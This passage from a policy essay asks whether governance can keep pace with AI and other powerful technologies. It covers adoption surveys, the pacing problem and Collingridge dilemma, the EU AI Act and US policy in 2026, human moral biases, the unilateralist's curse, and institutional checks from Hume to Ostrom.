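Adoption has risen since then. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, charts the same survey up to October 2026, when about 41 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, up from around 30 per cent in February. Among smaller firms, the October figures were 21 to 34 per cent. The large firms' share was about 12 per cent in September 2025, but much of the apparent jump between then and February came from a change in the question. The Bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and since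 November 2025 has asked about any business function.

Other surveys give far higher figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 88 per cent of surveyed organisations use AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, puts the figure at 69 per cent. Firm size explains part of the difference, since most American employers are tiny. But when Bonney and colleagues weighted firms by number of employees, the Census figure rose only to 32 per cent, so the surveys probably also differ in which firms they reach and what they ask. Even where adoption is high, it tends to be shallow. Nine in ten executives in *Firm Data on AI* reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years, and the executives surveyed used AI themselves for an average of an hour and a half a week. In a Goldman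 Sachs survey of small businesses that had been through its training programme, only 18 per cent of those using AI had fully built it into their core work, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

Individuals are quicker to adopt AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62 per cent of Americans said they were using generative AI in May 2026. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) says people have taken up language models faster than almost any earlier technology. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix.

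Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this comparison is misleading, because Instagram was of little use until a user's friends joined and Netflix charged a subscription. They add that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. The two sides are largely measuring different things. Hundreds of millions of people tried a chatbot very quickly, but most organisations have been slow to change how they work.

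That slowness is only modestly reassuring where dangerous uses are concerned. Individuals adopt new tools quickly, and a fraudster has no procurement process to follow or staff to retrain. He is still limited by the need for victims and, for some crimes, for materials and skills that no chatbot provides. But the hospitals and banks that have to defend themselves against him adopt slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that their economic argument doesn't settle the question of safety. Their case on safety rests mainly on a separate claim, that people can keep AI systems under control without first giving them the right goals. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

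### A steady difference is enough

The gap between technology and the rules that govern it can widen even if both move at a constant speed. Suppose a regulator takes 18 months to deal with each year's worth of technical change. After three years it has dealt with two years' worth and is one year behind. After nine years it is three years behind.

If a technology's power grows exponentially at a constant rate g and the capacity to govern it grows exponentially at a constant rate r, the ratio of power to capacity grows in proportion to e^((g − r)t), where t is the time in years. The ratio rises whenever g is larger than r. Human nature changes at a rate close to zero, so the gap claim is compatible with everything Bloom and colleagues found about research productivity.

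But the picture of technology and law as two diverging lines exaggerates the problem, because legislators don't have to write a new law for every new product. A law against fraud covers fraud by letter, telephone and chatbot. Legislatures also move in jumps, as the American states did when they passed workmen's compensation acts after decades of doing little. Some gaps can last a long time without hurting anyone, so the size of a gap is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

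### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The law professor Gary Marchant and his colleagues popularised the term "pacing problem" in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). Marchant identified two causes. Legislators often write laws as if technology won't change, so the wording fits the technology that existed when the law passed. Legislatures, agencies and courts have also become slower at changing rules, partly because each change has to go through more procedure and face more opposition.

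Clarke and Whittlestone list further reasons. Developers know more about a new technology than the officials who oversee it, and technology companies can pay for talent that governments can't afford. Interest groups lobby to keep subsidies and loopholes. Clarke and Whittlestone give the historical example of a cluster of deaths that followed the unregulated spread of alternating-current power lines in New York in the late nineteenth century. Several of these causes have little to do with speed. For example, working faster wouldn't help a parliament pass a law that an industry can block.

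Harm is also hard to anticipate. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government could change its course cheaply, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. In the first decade of the twentieth century, a British royal commission treated the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads as their most serious problem. By the time people understood what cars would do to cities and the air, whole countries depended on them.

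AI already offers examples of the first half of the dilemma. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many people predicted AI would soon be used to manipulate elections, which had not happened on the scale they feared, while harm from chatbots that flatter their users surprised most observers. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published a description of AI in 2026. His technical predictions proved very accurate, but he later conceded that his predictions about AI's social effects were mostly in the wrong direction. A legislature is unlikely to predict those effects better than he did.

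### When do rules come too late?

A late rule isn't always a useless one, and what makes the difference is how soon the harm becomes permanent. Suppose the clock starts on the day a dangerous use becomes practical. Rules come too late if

time to notice + time to agree + time to enforce > time to irreversible harm

The left side, the response time, was a quarter of a century or more for Ogburn's forests, but much of the damage was reversible because trees grow back. Americans also hunted the passenger pigeon in those decades, and the few laws to protect it came too late or went unenforced. The last known bird died in 1914, and no later law could reverse the extinction.

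Thalidomide shows how little time regulators can have to prevent harm. A West German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957 and withdrew it in November 1961, by which time it had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Four years is fast for most regulation, but thalidomide could cause these defects within a few weeks of early pregnancy. In the United States, a company needed approval before it could sell a new drug, and Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to give it without better evidence of safety. Because this rule already existed, she could withhold approval without knowing that the drug caused birth defects or waiting for Congress to act.

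The condition also explains why the four speeds matter differently. Slow adoption by firms gives governments more time to make rules about jobs or office work. It adds much less time for controlling a weapon that a few people could use, because that time depends on how soon those people can afford it. For AI, publishing a model's weights is itself irreversible. If a company finds a dangerous capability in a closed model, a government that wants to keep that capability out of general circulation has to act before an open model matches it. By Epoch AI's estimates, that leaves between three months and a year.

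### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union started writing AI rules earlier than most governments, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal would ban a few uses of AI, impose duties on "high-risk" ones such as sorting job applicants, and leave most others alone. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single use to classify. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the proposal was still being negotiated, and in 2023 the European Parliament added duties for developers of general-purpose models.

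The table below lists the main steps alongside METR's time horizons for leading models at the time. GPT-3's value comes from METR's earlier set of tasks, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

| Date | Step in the AI Act | Leading model and its 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law | GPT-3: about 9 seconds |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach agreement | GPT-4: 3.5 minutes |
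| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | – |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses begin to apply | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 60 minutes |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | GPT-5: 214 minutes |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines | Claude Mythos Preview: at least 16 hours |
| December 2027 and August 2028 | High-risk duties begin to apply | – |

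Most of the high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), that law took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the old deadline. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. With the delay, the core of the 2021 proposal will begin to apply more than six and a half years after the Commission published it.

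The comparison is a little unfair to the Act. Models' ability to complete longer programming tasks does not weaken its ban on scoring citizens by their social behaviour. The rules for general-purpose models also went from a parliamentary text to enforceable duties in about three years, which is quick for a law that binds 27 countries. But the measured horizon grew more than 250-fold over the same period.

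The details of a rule can also become outdated. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetical operations. Ball argues that as computing gets cheaper, fixed thresholds like this catch smaller companies that nobody meant to regulate. They can also miss the models that matter, and he says many of them would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which owed their strength more to a new training method than to scale. The Commission can adjust its threshold without a new law, so officials can fix this part of the problem if they notice it in time.

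### The United States in late 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and most of its binding AI-specific rules come from the states. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a trade group's count reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar requirements, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

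State laws can be slow or fragile too. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, postponed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a weaker law based on notifying people. In Utah, a bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports passed a House committee without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

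The federal government has put more effort into overriding these laws than into replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that neither the order nor the policy statement is a statute, and opponents dispute whether the president or an agency has the power to override state law.

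Congress may still act. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would cover developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its first version would have barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a rewrite that would override only weaker state laws. They also expect the states may move faster than Congress. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objects to a proposal to stop states from making new rules for three years. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that he said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" to a panel in Washington.

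The main federal step of the autumn was a voluntary agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists the accord's terms, which include controls to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, an internal team to check those controls, and outside audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the target dates that the White House announced after a meeting on 3 December. The companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

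The accord would take about four months to go from signature to minimum standards, far less than any of the laws described here. It can move that fast partly because it leaves out enforcement. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding rules. A company that breaks a public promise might face a claim that it deceived its customers, but the accord gives no official the power to stop a release or impose a fine. It shortens the response time only for companies that sign it and keep their word.

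## Which human dispositions make powerful technology hard to govern?

On its strong reading, premise 3 of the gap claim is that governing powerful technology well takes traits that people commonly lack. Persson and Savulescu defended that reading at length in a 2012 book and summarised the argument in an article, *Unfit for the future* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012). They argue that for most of human history, people lived in groups of no more than about 150 and had tools that could affect only a few acres. The most important moral rules were those against harming other members of the group. These rules worked well enough in a village, but they offer little protection against global pollution or weapons that can reach any city.

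Persson and Savulescu argue that five dispositions make powerful technology hard to govern. People favour the near future, care mostly about family and acquaintances, and can't sympathise in proportion to the number of people suffering. They also judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful failures to act, and feel less responsible for a result when many others helped to cause it. Psychologists have tested all five, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

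### Distance in time

A bias towards the near future weakens governance because precautions require sacrifices before they bring benefits. Savulescu and Persson argue that drastic action on climate change would benefit neither the people who make the sacrifices nor their children. A politician who proposes such action is asking voters to give something up now and will have no benefits to show them by the next election.

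In the early 1990s the economist Maureen Cropper and her colleagues asked about 3,000 American households to choose between programmes that would save lives now and ones that would save more lives later. The median respondent treated one life saved today as worth about six saved in 25 years, and more than 40 saved in 100 years. But when Shane Frederick asked about the same trade-off in several other ways, most people valued present and future lives equally in some versions. Some of Cropper's respondents were also optimistic about the future rather than indifferent to it, because they assumed that future technology would provide other ways to save people.

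Impatience about money is a more reliable finding. In 2022, Kai Ruggeri and a large team asked 13,629 people in 61 countries standard questions about choosing between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, and found much the same pattern everywhere.

Neither result shows that impatience affects how people vote. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra came closer in 2009, when they compared American election results with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparation, although they estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. But voters may simply not have noticed the preparation, since a relief cheque is easier to see than a prevented flood. Either way, a president who wants votes has a reason to neglect preparation.

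### Distance between people

If people care mainly about those close to them, a government that answers to its own citizens will give little weight to the harm its technology does abroad. Savulescu and Persson give the example of climate change, where rich countries emit the most greenhouse gas per person while poor countries suffer most of the damage.

Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin measured how quickly generosity falls off. They asked 310 American students to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, and then found how much money each student would give up so that the person at a given place on the list would receive $75. The answers closely fitted a simple curve:

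v = V / (1 + kN)

Here N is the person's place on the list, v is the amount the student would give up for that person, and V is the curve's value at a distance of zero. The constant k measures how fast generosity falls with distance, and was about 0.05. At that value, the student would give up half of V for the twentieth person, a sixth of V for the hundredth, and less still for the billions of people further away.

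The money was imaginary, but other researchers have found the same curve in several countries. It may still not be universal. Leonid Tiokhin and colleagues adapted the method for poor communities in Bangladesh and Indonesia, where many people can't read. They found that social distance had no independent effect on generosity there, though it did among the Americans they tested. This result fits adaptive plasticity better than a fixed circle of concern, so we should be cautious about calling the pattern human nature.

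### Numbers

People who can't sympathise in proportion to the number of victims will worry only slightly more about a disaster that kills a million people than about one that kills a thousand. The worst accidents with powerful technologies would be very large and very rare, and a public that reacts to them in roughly the same way as to smaller ones will want too little spent on preventing them.

The usual evidence is a 1993 study by William Desvousges and colleagues. They asked about 1,200 visitors to shopping malls how much their households would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. One group read that this would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Peter Diamond and colleagues similarly found that people would pay about as much to protect 0.7 million acres of wilderness as 1.3 million.

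After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, surveys of this kind could help decide how much a polluter owed. Carson (1997) defended them in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*. He conceded that a survey can produce such insensitivity but denied that it is the general result. He found more than 30 tests that, like the bird study, asked separate groups about different amounts, and in most of them people would pay more for the larger amount. Carson also notes that Desvousges and Diamond were among those who testified for oil and chemical companies.

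The bird study was flawed because its questionnaire also described the birds as a share of the whole population. The shares ranged from "much less than 1%" to about 2%, so respondents who paid attention to them had little reason to give very different answers.

People aren't blind to numbers, then, but their concern usually grows much more slowly than the numbers do. Strict proportion would be an odd standard for payments, since a household that offered $80 for 2,000 birds would have to offer $8,000 for 200,000. That problem doesn't arise when people judge which of two programmes does more good. David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked students to rate plans that would each save 4,500 refugees by providing clean water. The students thought the plan did more good in a camp of 11,000 people than in one of 250,000.

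### Acts, omissions and shared blame

Savulescu and Persson argue that common-sense morality ties responsibility to causation. People feel much guiltier about harm they cause than about harm they fail to prevent. An official who approves a dangerous drug can therefore expect more blame than one who delays a useful drug, even if the delay kills more people. Similarly, a government that does nothing about a slow danger can expect less blame than one whose remedy hurts somebody.

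Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron gave 57 students a story about a tennis player, John, who dines with his opponent before a match and knows that one ingredient will make the other man ill. In one version, John recommends the dish that contains it. In another, the opponent orders the dish himself and John says nothing. Most students thought John behaved worse in the first version, although he wanted the same result in both. Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated the experiment with 313 people in 2020 and also found this difference, which was a little under half a standard deviation.

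This disposition can also help governance. It inclines people to leave things alone when they are unsure, which is often wise with a technology whose effects nobody understands. Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide is an example.

Sharing responsibility can make each person less likely to act. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom, and one speaker, actually a recording, appeared to have a seizure. Among students who thought nobody else could hear, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 per cent of those who thought four others were. A 2011 meta-analysis of experiments with more than 7,000 people confirmed that bystanders make each person less likely to help, though the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies.

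The victim, however, is almost exactly as likely to get help from five bystanders as from one. If each of the five helps with a probability of 31 per cent, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 per cent. Diluted responsibility therefore does little damage when one volunteer is enough, as when a single engineer can report a fault. Climate change is a much worse case, because billions of people each have to cut their emissions and nobody can do it for them. Savulescu and Persson add that shame doesn't work well there either, because one person's share of the harm is too small for anyone to notice.

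### Can voters correct for these biases?

Individual failings might not matter much if large groups reliably made good decisions. A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 offers some hope of this. Suppose voters choose between two policies, one of which is correct, and each voter independently has the same chance of choosing it. If that chance is above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

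If 10,001 voters each have a 0.51 probability of voting correctly, the average number of correct votes is about 5,100. The standard deviation is √(10,001 × 0.51 × 0.49), or about 50. A majority needs 5,001 votes, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, even though each voter is barely more accurate than a coin toss.

Savulescu and Persson reverse the argument. If parochial altruism and the bias towards the near future make each voter slightly more likely to be wrong than right, a majority vote in a large electorate will almost certainly be wrong. If each of the same 10,001 voters has a 49 per cent chance of being right, the majority chooses correctly only about 2 per cent of the time.

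The arithmetic is correct, but both versions assume that voters make mistakes independently. Independent mistakes tend to cancel out, so a small advantage or disadvantage in each voter decides the result. Real voters watch the same news and follow the same parties, so they share many of their mistakes. Suppose that a voter's average chance of being right, p, is still 0.49, but that it rises and falls for everyone together from issue to issue, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. On some issues it will be 0.54, and the majority will almost certainly be right. Over many issues the majority will be right about 42 per cent of the time, or 58 per cent if the average is 0.51, rather than almost never or almost always.

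The theorem also fits the problem poorly because it applies only to people who want the same thing and disagree about how to get it. A voter who prefers cheap petrol today to a cooler climate in 2100 may fully understand the consequences. His choice is bad for people who haven't been born and can't vote, but he isn't mistaken about his own interests.

From this, Savulescu and Persson predict that democracies will probably fail to pass tough climate laws. Britain's Parliament had already passed one in 2008, with only a handful of members voting against it. The law set a binding target for cutting emissions by 2050, when few of those members would still be in office. It is a counterexample to the claim that democracies can't legislate for the distant future, though paying for the cuts has been harder than voting for the target.

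### Would benevolent people do better?

One way to test whether human nature makes powerful technology hard to govern is to imagine that people cared equally about everyone, including those far away or not yet born, but knew no more than they do now. Any problems that remained would need another explanation.

Some arms races would remain even if every government cared about the whole world. Suppose two such governments are neighbours. Neither can be sure of the other's intentions, and each thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other would attack an unarmed neighbour. If an attack would do 100 units of harm to the world and arming would do 5, the expected harm from staying unarmed is 10, so a benevolent government arms. It would stay unarmed only if it thought the chance of attack was below 5 per cent. Its neighbour then sees the new weapons. They are no evidence of good intentions,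 because a hostile government would have bought them too, and the neighbour has more reason to arm because they would make an attack more dangerous.

Political scientists call this the security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. It would end if everyone knew that everyone else was benevolent, because the chance of attack would then be zero. It persists because good intentions are hard to prove, especially for a government with an army.

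Actual people make competition more destructive than caution alone would. In *The Psychology of Negative-Sum Competition in Strategic Interactions*, Hsee, Zeng and colleagues studied pairs of people who could repeatedly benefit themselves at a greater cost to the other person. They report that people actively compete this way, often until both sides, including the winner, are worse off. Better motives would presumably stop this behavior, but they wouldn't stop an arms race that starts from reasonable caution.

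Accidents would remain too. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, and he was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. An equally decent officer with more faith in the equipment might have passed the warning up the chain of command.

### The unilateralist's curse

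A group of benevolent people can also do harm because there are many of them. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider cases in which any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each makes an honest estimate of whether the step would do more good than harm. Even if it would do more harm than good, anyone who overestimates its value by enough will take it.

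If each of n people has a probability p of making that mistake, and their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging the step, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 5 per cent for five people and 63 per cent for 100. The risk can grow much faster when the step is hard to judge. In one case that Bostrom and his co-authors work out, the step's harm equals one standard deviation of people's errors in judging it. Each person then has about a 16 per cent chance of misjudging it, and the chance that at least one of four people acts is about 50 per cent.

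The jury theorem and the unilateralist's curse both assume a group of people whose errors are independent. A vote depends on the middle of the range of opinion, where errors cancel. When anyone can act alone, the outcome depends on the most optimistic person, and a larger group is likely to contain someone more optimistic. Shared errors reduce this danger. If each of 100 people has a 1 per cent chance of acting by mistake, but they would all make the same mistake at the same time, the chance that somebody acts is still only 1 per cent.

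Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm and would offer some hunting. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed farmland across much of the country. In the late 1970s, the staff of The Progressive magazine worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it. They thought that nuclear secrecy was prolonging the Cold War, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping more countries build the bomb.

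The curse also works in reverse when everyone must agree. A unanimity rule stops one optimist from going ahead alone, but it also lets one pessimist block something good. If a treaty needs the consent of 100 countries and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that at least one does is again 63 per cent.

Real people behave roughly like this. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 people, including elected policymakers, doctors, judges and AI researchers. Everyone who could impose an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would further it. People often went ahead when the event looked only slightly better than the alternative, without allowing for what the others might know, and overall they imposed it too often.

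Lewis and colleagues also found that people disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and so sometimes declined to act even when acting looked worthwhile. This reluctance reduced the number of mistakes when only a few people could impose the event and they knew the stakes were high. It closely resembles the tendency to worry more about acts than omissions, which Persson and Savulescu regard as a moral defect. Removing it without also making people more doubtful of their own judgement would probably make the curse worse.

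Bostrom and colleagues propose that well-meaning people in this position should hold back enough to cancel the effect, for instance by demanding stronger evidence. In one worked example, somebody deciding alone should act if they estimate the action's value to be above zero, but each member of a group of four should act only if their estimate is above one standard deviation of the usual error. They could also hold a majority vote or obey an existing law. Even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would remove the bias towards action, though people are unlikely to adopt it. These remedies change who decides or how much evidence they need, without requiring anyone to become kinder.

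The obvious objection is that history owes a great deal to people who acted alone. Bostrom and his co-authors raise it, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier generations may have been so deferential that a little recklessness did them good. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, treats their concession of this point as a serious weakness in their case.

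I doubt the historical record settles much about the most dangerous technologies. The case for holding back is strongest where a mistake would be large and permanent. A society can argue with a dissident's pamphlet and ignore it if he is wrong, but it can't recall a virus or the instructions for making one.

### Character or circumstances?

Coyne objects that Persson and Savulescu misunderstand how technology does harm. He rejects the "instrumentalist" view that tools are neutral and their effects depend entirely on the people who use them. Whether anyone fires a nuclear weapon, for example, depends partly on the military system it belongs to. He also thinks the ecological crisis is more complicated than they suppose. Making and shipping the goods he buys causes pollution elsewhere, and his rubbish goes to a distant landfill, so he rarely sees the damage he contributes to. A more compassionate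 shopper would still have trouble finding out which purchases did the most harm.

Savulescu and Persson accept that political and economic systems make the problem worse, and that business interests and the media can keep good policies off the ballot. But they think those systems fail because of people's moral shortcomings. In their view, rich countries have the money and technology to deal with climate change and lack only the will.

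France emits about a third as much carbon dioxide per person as the United States, and few people would attribute the gap to inherited differences in psychology. Much of it comes from the nuclear power stations France built after the 1973 oil shock, mainly to reduce its dependence on imported oil. Circumstances and policy can therefore greatly change the harm a technology does while human nature stays the same. But France still emits far more than its share of what a stable climate would allow, so the comparison doesn't rule out the view that all rich countries do too little because their people don't care enough.

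The philosopher Michael Hauskeller objects instead to the biomedical remedy. He argues that the freedom to do wrong is worth having, even though a world without wrongdoing would seem better. Persson and Savulescu answer that people with improved motives would be as free as those who are already kind, who can do wrong but rarely want to. If Hauskeller is right, improving people's dispositions this way would take away some of that freedom, but he could still accept that their present dispositions are dangerous.

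### What better motives would and wouldn't cure

Better motives would do the most good where people knowingly cause harm because it falls mostly on others. Suppose 100 herders share a pasture, and one more cow earns its owner £10 but costs the village £30 in lost grazing, spread evenly. A selfish herder loses only 30p from the damage, so he keeps the cow. A herder who cares about everyone equally counts the full £30 and doesn't keep it, even if he expects his neighbours to be greedy. Sotala (2012), in his *Book review* of Unfit for the Future, says the best part of the book is its account of why self-interest fails to produce international cooperation, and that account explains this kind of failure well. Climate change is largely a failure of this kind, as is the neglect of disasters that will mostly hurt foreigners or people not yet born. Rules can help as well as benevolence, since Elinor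 Ostrom found many villages that protected their pastures with rules of their own.

Kinder governments would only partly ease arms races. They would start fewer wars, and they would need fewer weapons if they could prove their intentions. They would still need inspectors, because outsiders can't tell from a promise alone whether the government making it is benevolent or hostile.

Better motives would do very little to prevent harm that people don't know they are causing. Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as safer refrigerants, because the existing ones were poisonous or flammable. In 1974, scientists first warned that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. Even if Midgley had cared more about future generations, he wouldn't have known how the chemicals would affect the upper atmosphere.

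The strong reading of premise 3 is therefore true of only some dangers. Governing long-term, widely shared harms by goodwill alone would take more concern for strangers than most people have. Preventing a false alarm, a mistaken release or an arms race between cautious states depends more on what people know and who has the authority to act, and even morally perfect people would need rules for both.

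## Can institutions do what human nature does not?

If even morally perfect people would need rules, good rules might also work for people far from perfect. Several eighteenth-century writers thought a well-designed government didn't depend on its citizens or officials being good. If that also holds for governing powerful technology, premise 4 of the gap claim is false, and unchanged human dispositions need not make the technology harder to govern.

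### Government for knaves and devils

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a constitution should assume that every man is a knave, acting only from private interest. He found it strange that this could be "true in politics" and "false in fact", since most people are fairly honest in private life. His explanation was that honour restrains people much less when they act in a group, because their own party will approve of whatever they do for it. Voting makes this worse, because if self-interest sways 51 of 100 senators, the senate acts as if the other 49 didn't care about the public either.

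Hume's remedy was to divide power so that each body serves the public by pursuing its own interest. His main example was the House of Commons, which controlled the money and could have used it to take every other power from the Crown. He argued that the Commons held back because the Crown had many offices to give away and most members stood to lose from such a seizure. Opponents called this influence corruption, but Hume thought the constitution needed some of it.

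Alexander Hamilton borrowed Hume's maxim during the founding of the United States, and James Madison built a theory of government on the same idea in *The Federalist 51* (1788). Madison wrote that officials in each branch need the "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. A president, for example, has the veto as a means and the wish to keep his own power as a motive. Madison considered elections the main control on government, but said experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions". He also expected a large republic to be safer than a small one, because it would contain so many interests and sects that a majority could seldom unite to oppress the rest.

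Immanuel Kant argued in *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a state can work even if its citizens are not morally good. Some of his contemporaries said that only a nation of angels could keep a republic going. Kant replied that even devils could organise a state, "if only they are intelligent". Each devil needs general laws for his own protection but secretly wants to exempt himself from them. A good constitution sets these wishes against one another, so that the devils behave in public as if they didn't have them, and become good citizens without becoming morally better.

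Kant's argument assumes intelligent devils who want to survive and can foresee punishment. It doesn't apply to people who are willing to die in their own attacks.

### What the checks need in order to work

Suppose a knave gains G by breaking a rule, has a probability p of being caught, and loses F if he is. He will obey only if

p × F > G

If a factory saves £1 million by dumping its waste and inspectors catch one offender in ten, the penalty must exceed £10 million to deter it. The state therefore needs information to catch offenders and enforcement to make them pay. Inspectors also need a reason to check. An inspector who earns the same whether or not he checks, and who hopes to work for the factory one day, may not check carefully. Madison's answer was to give the job to a rival who gains by resisting the offender.

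Penalties fail to deter violations that are almost never detected. If the chance of detection were one in a million, the factory's penalty would have to exceed £1 trillion, which no court could collect. Penalties after the event are also of little use when the harm is permanent.

Between states, there is usually nobody to impose a penalty. Kant thought that independent states with no common power over them were in a condition of war even when they weren't fighting, but he feared that a world government would turn into a "soulless despotism". He relied instead on a balance between states and on commerce, which he considered incompatible with war. But in 1913 Britain was Germany's largest export market, and a year later the two countries were at war. Kant's argument about devils is therefore much more convincing within a country than between countries, where governments have to agree on limits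 for many of the most dangerous technologies.

### From villages to rival states

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying people who made and enforced their own rules without a central authority. In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin had argued that herders sharing a pasture would inevitably ruin it unless the state took it over or divided it into private property. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) reports a comparison of grassland in northern China, Mongolia and southern Siberia. Mongolia had let herders keep their traditional shared pastures and move with the seasons, and about a tenth of its grassland had deteriorated. About three-quarters had deteriorated in southern Siberia, where the state had set up collective farms, and more than a third in northern China, which had tried collectives and then private allocation.

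The result was similar in Nepal. Farmers there ran 97 irrigation systems built from mud, stone and trees, and a government agency ran 21 others, typically built from concrete and steel. Farmers at the far end of a canal, who get water last, grew more crops a year in the systems run by farmers. One modern system replaced five older ones but never reliably supplied more than two of the villages, because its designers had studied the engineering and ignored the farmers' rules for sharing water.

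Ostrom looked for particular rules that all the successful communities had in common and couldn't find any. What they shared was more general, and she summarised it in eight conditions:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more contribute more.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
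4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and increase for repeat offenders.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government accepts the users' right to make rules.
8. Large systems have several layers of organisation, starting with local ones.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (2010) examined 91 studies that tested these conditions and found the conditions well supported. But the studies can't easily show whether meeting the conditions helps people preserve their forest, because people who already trust each other may find it easier to do both.

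These findings also complicate Hume's maxim. According to Ostrom and her co-authors, some users of a shared resource are knaves who never cooperate, but others will cooperate if they are sure nobody is exploiting them, and a few will cooperate before others do. When outsiders impose rules without consulting users, the users may treat the rules as a game of "cops and robbers". A constitution that treats everyone as a knave could therefore lose cooperation that people would have given voluntarily.

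It is less clear that the conditions extend to the whole world. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues that they do, because local and global commons pose the same basic problem. Ostrom and colleagues were more cautious and listed six difficulties. A global agreement involves billions of people, and their cultures and wealth differ widely. The shared resources also affect one another. Change is speeding up, so past lessons apply less and less. Treaties bind only the governments that agree to them, so each government can hold out for special treatment. Villagers who ruined a pasture could once move elsewhere, but humanity has no other planet to move to if global rules fail.

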